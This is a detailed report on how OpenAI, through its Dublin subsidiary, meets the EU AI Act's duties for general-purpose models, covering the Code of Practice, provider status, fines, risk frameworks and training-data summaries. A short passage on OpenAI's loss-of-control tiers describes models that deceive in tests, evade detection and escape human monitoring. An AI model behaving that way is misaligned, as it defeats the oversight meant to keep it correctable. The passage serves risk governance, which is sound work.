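# OpenAI Ireland and OpenAI's compliance with the EU AI Act

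## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and OpenAI's signature of the Code

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as those it classes as "high-risk", but one chapter concerns the companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. Since 2 August 2025 those companies have had legal duties in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is one of them and has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that spells out the duties. OpenAI names a Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the legal provider of its models in the EU.

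### The models and the duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition, reproduced in the law firm DLA Piper's summary *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Generality is hard to measure, so under the European Commission's guidelines a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters takes roughly that many operations. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. They do not bind the courts, but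 the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A model with systemic risk is one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged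 it to do so.

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains four main duties:

- Technical documentation. The provider describes how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keeps the description up to date, and hands it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
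- Information for downstream developers. Companies that build the model into their own products must get enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- A copyright policy. The provider needs a way to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to detect and respect the notices with which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining.
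- A training-content summary. The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training-content summary has to be public. The technical documentation goes to authorities, who must keep it confidential, so outsiders have little information for checking whether a provider complies with Article 53. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there.

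Article 55 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) places further obligations on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the models' development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Finally, they must protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

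### Dates, powers and fines

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released on the EU market from that date. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's older models are therefore still in a transition period, while each newer one has had to comply since its release.

These rules carried no penalties in their first year, because the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but enforcement against model providers began on schedule.

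The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Within the month, it used its power to request information. It can also take a model off the market. Asked by a journalist on 11 September 2026 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who quotes the remark from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

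The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began. Evaluators can be given up to the same depth of access as the provider's own employees, which can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint independent experts for the work after reviewing any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of infringement.

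Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to OpenAI because its turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act's substantive duties, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly or incompletely, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, lower or raise the fine.

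### What the Code contains and what signing is worth

The Code of Practice turns the short, general duties in Articles 53 and 55 into specific measures. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting from July 2024, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and governments. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

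The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records the model's properties, training process, types of data, computing needs and energy use. Under the Copyright chapter, providers agree to follow machine-readable opt-outs, forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, and name a contact point for complaints. The Safety and Security chapter is the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it identifies, assesses and reduces systemic risks, and what level of risk it will accept before it releases a model. DLA Piper notes that the chapter also requires external evaluation in most circumstances, although the drafters had discussed dropping this requirement. Providers must also complete the training-content summary, which has its own template outside the Code,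 whether or not they sign the Code.

Article 53 lets providers "rely on" an approved code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies draw up. Only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption that the provider complies. The Code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they meet the law, but the Commission can still find that they do not.

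Signing the Code has practical benefits. The European Commission says in its answers on the signing process that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets fines. A signatory can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses these benefits for that chapter. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

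The European Commission also promised signatories leniency for the first year. In its general questions and answers on the Code, it said that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Its answers on signing are more guarded, and say only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" regard such a company as having broken its commitments. The Commission gave up little at the time, since it could not fine anyone before August 2026. The promise would be useful to a company like OpenAI in any later dispute about what it did in that first year. It does not apply to commitments still unfulfilled after 2 August 2026.

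### How OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its intention to sign on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code appeared. Among the leading developers, only France's Mistral AI had committed earlier, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made signing conditional on approval of the current version of the text by the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office invited signatures on 17 July and asked for a form signed by someone with authority to bind the provider, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

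The condition was met by 1 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool that day and published the first signatories, including OpenAI. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The signatory list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not date individual signatures, so the public record shows only that OpenAI signed between the announcement and 1 August. The list notes no limit on OpenAI's signature, which therefore covers all three chapters. It names the signatory only as "OpenAI", without specifying which company in the group signed.

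Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Kroet, Meta argued that the text would hold back innovation and that European policy was on "the wrong path". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

OpenAI's main stated reason for signing was that the Code matched what it already did. In its post, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025. It also listed the system cards that accompany its major releases, its public hub of safety test results and its network of outside testers, and claimed that this work had helped to make the Code workable. These practices were all voluntary, so OpenAI could change them as it liked. Because OpenAI signed the Code, the AI Office will check whether it follows the comparable measures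 there.

Most of the post covers other subjects. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," OpenAI wrote. It asked that compliance with the Code and the Act be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses, but did not ask the same for itself. It also asked the EU to examine how EU rules affect the supply of energy and of training data, on which the Act gives OpenAI duties. The post launched an infrastructure campaign, the "OpenAI for Countries European Rollout". OpenAI said it had submitted expressions of interest in joining consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", and offered to help raise national funds for AI start-ups. It also proposed new partnerships with governments and promoted its plan to bring ChatGPT to secondary schools across Estonia.

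### The earlier lobbying

OpenAI had been trying to influence the Act for three years by then. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that TIME magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict requirements on traceability and human oversight. The company followed up in September 2022 with a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that others could use the model in high-risk ways.

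In the white paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and asked to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, and then took the remark back.

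The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, before the final negotiations, included much of what OpenAI wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it no longer contained the amendment on human-seeming output. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. It is harder to say how much OpenAI influenced the outcome, because Microsoft and Google were making the same case. OpenAI said that it had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

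Parliament's text instead set fewer requirements for the makers of "foundation models", the forerunners of the Act's general-purpose AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company supported this separate category. OpenAI had opposed the high-risk label but accepted a lighter regime designed for companies like itself. The Code is part of that regime, so signing it in July 2025 was consistent with OpenAI's earlier position.

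## Who counts as the provider: OpenAI Ireland's legal role

The Act places its duties on "the provider" of a model, so it matters which company in the OpenAI group that is. OpenAI says it is the group's Dublin subsidiary, although the group trains and tests its models in the United States. The Act's wording can be read to allow this, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines explain how the definition of a provider applies within a corporate group.

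### The definition and the two routes

Article 3(3) defines a provider as an entity that both develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not for payment. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list several ways to do this, including offering the model through a programming interface or cloud service, or building it into a web chatbot.

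If an American developer meets both conditions itself, it is the provider and needs an authorised representative in the EU. Under Article 54, the representative works under a written mandate, checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The American company remains responsible for testing the model and reducing its risks, and it remains exposed to fines under Article 101.

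Alternatively, a company in the EU can act as provider. It needs no representative, but it must meet the provider's duties itself, and the Commission can fine it for a breach.

OpenAI has chosen an EU-based provider. In section 6 of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it manages systemic risk published in May 2026, OpenAI calls OpenAI Ireland Limited "the provider of OpenAI's GPAI-SR models in the EU", where GPAI-SR means general-purpose AI with systemic risk. The framework also makes the Irish company responsible for compliance with the Code of Practice, which the Commission's list of signatories does not specify. An American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the framework is also meant to satisfy.

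OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also names OpenAI Ireland Ltd as the provider of the model, which reached the EU market on 3 September 2026. The summary uses the form that the AI Office designed for training-content summaries, and its entry for the authorised representative is "Not applicable (provider established in the Union)".

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic uses the same arrangement. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 names Anthropic Ireland, Limited, also in Dublin, as the provider and lists the representative as "Not applicable". If the Commission rejected OpenAI's reading of the Act, it would have to examine Anthropic's too. The companies' agreement does not make the reading correct, and both have an interest in it.

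### The company in Dublin

OpenAI Ireland was established on 24 March 2023 and at first served as the group's EU representative for data protection law. On 15 February 2024 it became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to users in the EU and began to earn revenue from products such as ChatGPT, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. It also became the data controller for those users, legally answerable for how OpenAI handles their personal data. OpenAI thus gave its Irish company the leading role in the EU well before the AI Act's duties on model providers began in August 2025.

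OpenAI Ireland was very small in 2024. According to its *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year, it had an average of 17 employees, including directors, up from three in 2023. Eight of the 17 worked in administration. The company had net assets of €441,963 and share capital of a single €1 share, but large sums passed through it. At the end of 2024 it owed almost €27 million in value-added tax and about €101 million to other OpenAI companies, which owed it about €127 million.

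It has grown quickly since. In February 2026 it had 60 employees in engineering, sales, privacy, user operations, finance and human resources (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin*, 2026). By July it had more than 100, and OpenAI announced 250 more jobs over two years and an 88,000-square-foot head office in the Dublin docklands (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles*). In October, when it had more than 120 employees in Ireland, OpenAI announced plans for another 200 jobs (Telecompaper, *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*). Some of the new staff will work in an "Applied AI Lab" intended to help European businesses deploy AI (Kitson, *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin*, 2026).

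These numbers show that Dublin is now a real office, not just a postal address, but they are weaker evidence that it can do a model provider's work. The February and July reports mostly list the functions of a sales and support headquarters. Both include engineering, but neither mentions safety research or model evaluation.

OpenAI Ireland is also the reporting company in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. It gained a further duty under that act, the EU's law on online platforms, when the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026. It also appears as OpenAI's lobbying entity in Germany. In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it reports spending between €180,001 and €190,000 on lobbying in 2025 and lists a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany as one of its aims.

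### What the Irish board oversees

Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to defining who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. They also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

OpenAI has assigned the oversight role "for EU purposes" to the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland. The 2024 accounts, which the board approved in July 2025, list four directors: Michael Treacy, John Herlihy, Emma Redmond and Robert Wu. Redmond, formerly chief privacy officer at the payments company Stripe, leads OpenAI in Ireland and is its head of EU privacy, according to The Irish Times. The German register lists her as an associate general counsel and the company's authorised signatory. The directors received €100,000 in total for serving on the board in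 2024. The board may have changed since the accounts were approved, and in August 2026 they were still the latest attached to the German entry.

OpenAI says little about what the board's oversight involves. It promises to present material updates of the framework to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of the group. Proposals for updates come from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, the heads of its safety and security teams, its chief compliance officer, its general counsel or its executives, and its legal department runs the process. OpenAI does not say whether the Irish board can reject an update, demand further tests or stop a model from being released in the EU. It refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides on releases.

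A board that receives information and supervises from a distance may well be enough for the oversight role in the Code, since oversight is different from management and many parent companies separate the two. But the Irish company is also the legal provider, so if the AI Office demands documents, access to a model or a new safeguard, the company must obtain them from colleagues in the United States. That would normally require an intragroup agreement obliging the American companies to cooperate. OpenAI says in the framework that both companies "maintain internal governance structures and practices" to meet the law, but does not describe such an agreement.

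### Can a subsidiary be the provider?

OpenAI Ireland had 17 people in 2024, so it cannot have developed OpenAI's models by itself. Its status as a provider therefore depends on the other half of the definition, which covers a company that has a model developed. The closest example in the Commission's guidelines supports OpenAI. If actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, and A places the model on the market, A is the provider. The Act's definition does not require A and B to be unrelated. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025) similarly includes both organisations that train a model and those that commission one in the definition.

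The guidelines also treat later development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle. On OpenAI's reading, the American companies can therefore keep training and updating a model for OpenAI Ireland without becoming providers themselves.

The weak point in the case for treating OpenAI Ireland as the provider is whether the American companies work on its behalf. A company that commissions a model would ordinarily decide what it wants and pay for it. OpenAI Ireland, however, is a wholly controlled subsidiary. In 2024 its parent paid it on a "cost-plus" basis, covering its costs and adding a margin, as groups often do with a subsidiary that performs services for them. In its contracts with customers, OpenAI Ireland acted as an agent and recorded revenue "on a net basis", which in accounting means that it arranged sales for someone else and counted only its own share as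 revenue.

That looks more like a sales office than a company that commissions frontier models, but it is not conclusive. Accounting rules and the AI Act define roles for different purposes, and the accounts cover a year in which the provider duties did not yet apply. OpenAI may have rewritten its internal contracts since then. OpenAI Ireland also used an exemption to omit transactions with the rest of the group from its accounts, so they do not show whether it paid for any development.

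Another passage in the guidelines suggests that the American company is the provider. When an "upstream actor" develops a model and first makes it available on the EU market to a "downstream actor" that builds it into a product, the Commission regards the upstream actor as the provider of the model. If OpenAI's American developer is upstream and OpenAI Ireland downstream, the American company would be the provider and OpenAI Ireland would be responsible only for the product, such as ChatGPT. The same applies if the handover takes place outside the EU, unless the developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU. OpenAI could hardly rely on that exception, since the group wants to sell its models in Europe.

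But the Commission seems to have had separate businesses in mind, such as a model developer and a software firm that buys access. A transfer between two companies in one group may not count as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". In that case, the model would first reach the market when OpenAI Ireland offers it to customers, which would support OpenAI's argument. The condition about the provider's "own name or trademark" is also unclear, because the Irish company shares the OpenAI name with its parent.

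The guidelines do not settle the matter, because the Commission says its examples need case-by-case assessment and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. OpenAI's reading is reasonable, since the words "has developed" are broad and the Irish company deals directly with EU users. The argument for it would be stronger if OpenAI published evidence that the Irish company commissions the models or helps decide on their release.

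If the Commission decided that the American developer was the provider, rather than OpenAI Ireland, the developer would have needed an authorised representative before it placed a model such as GPT-6 Astra on the EU market. OpenAI could correct this for the future by appointing OpenAI Ireland. The duties to document the models, assess their risks and report incidents would stay the same, but the American company would owe them instead of the Irish one.

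### Whose turnover limits a fine?

Which company counts as the provider could matter more for the size of a fine. The 3% limit in Article 101 depends on the provider's turnover, but neither the Act nor the guidelines say whether a subsidiary's turnover includes its parent's.

The OpenAI group had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, so a limit of 3% of group turnover would be about $392 million. OpenAI Ireland does not disclose its turnover in its abridged accounts, but it could be far below the group's if it includes only the company's own share of sales. If it was under €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million would apply instead.

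EU competition law suggests that the group's turnover would count. Courts in competition cases treat a parent and a subsidiary it controls as a single "undertaking" and calculate the maximum fine from their combined turnover. The Court of Justice applied the same idea to data protection fines in its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023. The Commission would have good reason to argue for this approach under the AI Act, since otherwise any developer could lower its maximum fine by naming a small subsidiary as provider. But Article 101 refers to "providers", not undertakings, so a company could contest the point.

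Even the lower limit, €15 million, is about 34 times the Irish company's net assets at the end of 2024. On those figures, the group would in practice have to supply the money.

### Brussels supervises, not Dublin

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, a company with its main EU establishment in Ireland deals mainly with the Irish Data Protection Commission, which leads on cross-border cases, instead of with a separate authority in each country. OpenAI has had this advantage since its Irish company became the data controller in February 2024.

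Naming a Dublin company as the provider does not give OpenAI a national lead regulator for its general-purpose AI models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of these models' providers. The Commission would have the same power if OpenAI had chosen Paris or Munich, where it also has offices, or had stayed an American provider with a representative in the EU. According to the Commission, providers send their documents directly to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND.

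Ireland's own AI Office is meant to coordinate the Irish authorities that enforce other parts of the Act. Those parts mainly concern AI systems, the finished products and tools that companies build on models, such as one an employer uses to select job applicants. Even here, the Irish authorities have a limited role in relation to OpenAI, because Article 75 also gives the European AI Office powers to monitor a system when the same provider makes both the system and its model, as with ChatGPT. According to the European Commission, an Irish authority that needs a model's technical documentation for its own work can ask the European AI Office to request it from the provider, even when that provider has its registered office in Dublin.

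## What OpenAI has documented and published

The AI Office can see far more of OpenAI's compliance work than the public can. Under the Code, it receives the full Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, and it can request the technical documentation. The public gets a summary of the framework, system cards for major releases, and the training-content summaries. Outsiders cannot see the confidential documents, so they cannot tell whether information missing from a public document is also missing from the AI Office's version.

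OpenAI described this work in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement dated 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The statement cites OpenAI's two risk frameworks, system cards, outside testers and collaboration with American and British government institutes that study AI safety. It also mentions that OpenAI endorsed a second EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. It does not mention copyright or the training-content summaries, although two of those summaries are dated within the two days before the statement.

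### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the 20-page Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, about ten months after it signed the Code. The document is a public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

OpenAI defines systemic risks as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The AI Act has no such figures. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the Act's recital 110 mentions risks to public health and safety, democratic processes and economic security. Election interference could do grave damage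 without coming near either of OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI lists it among the risks it covers.

The framework covers the four risk areas that signatories to the Code must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the first three areas.

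| Risk area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
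| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceptive only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly equals an expert on long tasks; able to evade detection reliably across many tests | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control |

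The two upper CBRN tiers do not include nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it prioritizes biological threats because they could be more severe.

OpenAI has published no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Its stated reason is that measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, may address these risks better than tests before release. That is plausible for influence operations, which depend on accounts, audiences and scale that a laboratory test can hardly reproduce. The Code nevertheless calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also included a section on risk tiers in a template framework drawn mainly from the Code. Unless OpenAI's confidential framework contains tiers for manipulation,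 the company falls short of the Code on this point.

OpenAI also calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement. None of the three tier descriptions mentions self-improvement, so it is hard to tell which part OpenAI regards as settled.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether it may have reached a new tier, and checks the results against other evidence, such as tests by human experts. It then considers how likely and how large the remaining harm would be with safeguards in place. If that risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail.

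OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out, which leaves a safety margin. But it does not define an acceptable level for any of the four risks or say which safeguards each tier requires. It bases the decision on "a holistic judgment", which outsiders cannot check against the published text.

The framework is also weaker than the Code on outside evaluation. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, while the Code requires external evaluation in most circumstances. OpenAI uses outside testers, but the published framework does not commit it to using them for any particular model.

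### How it relates to the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies the parts of the Preparedness Framework that are relevant to the law. The older policy does not depend on legal computing thresholds, and it may define catastrophic risk differently.

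The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group also reviews a separate report on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release.

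The highest levels of the two scales appear to correspond. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description nearly matches the definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence. The Code calls for at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so if Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs to add a higher one.

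### Model Reports, reviews and revisions

OpenAI records its risk assessment and safeguards for each covered model in a Model Report. It publishes "details" of the assessments in system cards or other launch documents, but the public cannot tell how much OpenAI leaves out.

OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Reasons could include further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model in OpenAI's products, or a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

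The six-month check may rarely matter for OpenAI's leading models. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market in December 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the first two each had a successor in less than five months.

OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the "Effective Dates" of the Californian law and the Code. If OpenAI counts from August 2025, when the EU duties began, the first assessment for the Code was due in August 2026. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it must make and carry out a plan to correct this. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update, but it does not promise to publish the assessment.

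There is no sign of a material update to the framework since May, though OpenAI's copy has no changelog. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' online policies, lists several small changes to the web page in September in its *Document monitoring timeline* (2026). One removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). However, the service tracks the short announcement page, so it could miss a change to the linked PDF.

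The framework may need to be revised because it relies on the Preparedness Framework for details of release decisions, and that document is changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold.

### When the training-content summaries appeared

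A provider must publish the training-content summary no later than the day the model reaches the EU market, according to the European Commission. It must post the summary in a clearly visible place on its website and alongside the model wherever the model is distributed. If later training on more data changes the summary's content, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

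| Model | EU release | Date on OpenAI's summary | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | No summary known | None known |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None known |

The date on each summary is that of its last update, so OpenAI may have first published it earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and the GPT-5.5 summary are both labelled "v1". But AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, describes a version of the GPT-5.5 summary last updated on 26 June, so OpenAI changed at least the date in July without changing the version number. An even earlier version could exist.

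The evidence that OpenAI was late is stronger for GPT-5.2. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary. OpenAI therefore missed the deadline for GPT-5.2 by nearly three months at least. The July dates suggest that it was finishing the work just before fines became possible. OpenAI published the summary for GPT-6 Astra, the first of the four models released after that point, a day early.

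*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the campaign group Open Future, criticised the delay. OpenAI had published only one sentence about GPT-5's training data, in the system card, which said that the data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Open Future pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code, and so had expressly acknowledged the duty they were neglecting. It suggested that each company was waiting for another to publish first. It also suspected that they did not want to reveal how similar their training data was, since all of them used nearly everything publicly available.

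Open Future had also warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the August 2027 deadline that applies to older models. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. In each summary, it states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one.

The Commission also questioned whether leading developers were meeting the duty to summarise their training data, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. The Commission's promise of leniency in the first year may not help OpenAI, since it applied to commitments under the Code and the summary is a separate legal duty.

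OpenAI does not answer any of this criticism in its July statement or on its help page about the Act. On the help page, it says only that it publishes the summaries in accordance with its obligations.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the size of the training data in the template's broad bands, with the highest band ticked for every type: more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only crawler OpenAI names is its own, GPTBot, and it dates the crawled data from about 2018 to December 2025. OpenAI may also have used people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. Other material came from OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.4, and from professionals who created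 examples of office work.

The summary is much less informative about where the data came from. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and does not specify which of the archive's many editions it used. It confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties but names none. When asked whether it had bought licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

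The largest omission is a list of the top 10% of domains OpenAI scraped, which the Commission's template calls for. OpenAI instead lists kinds of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", so a publisher cannot tell from this whether OpenAI collected its pages.

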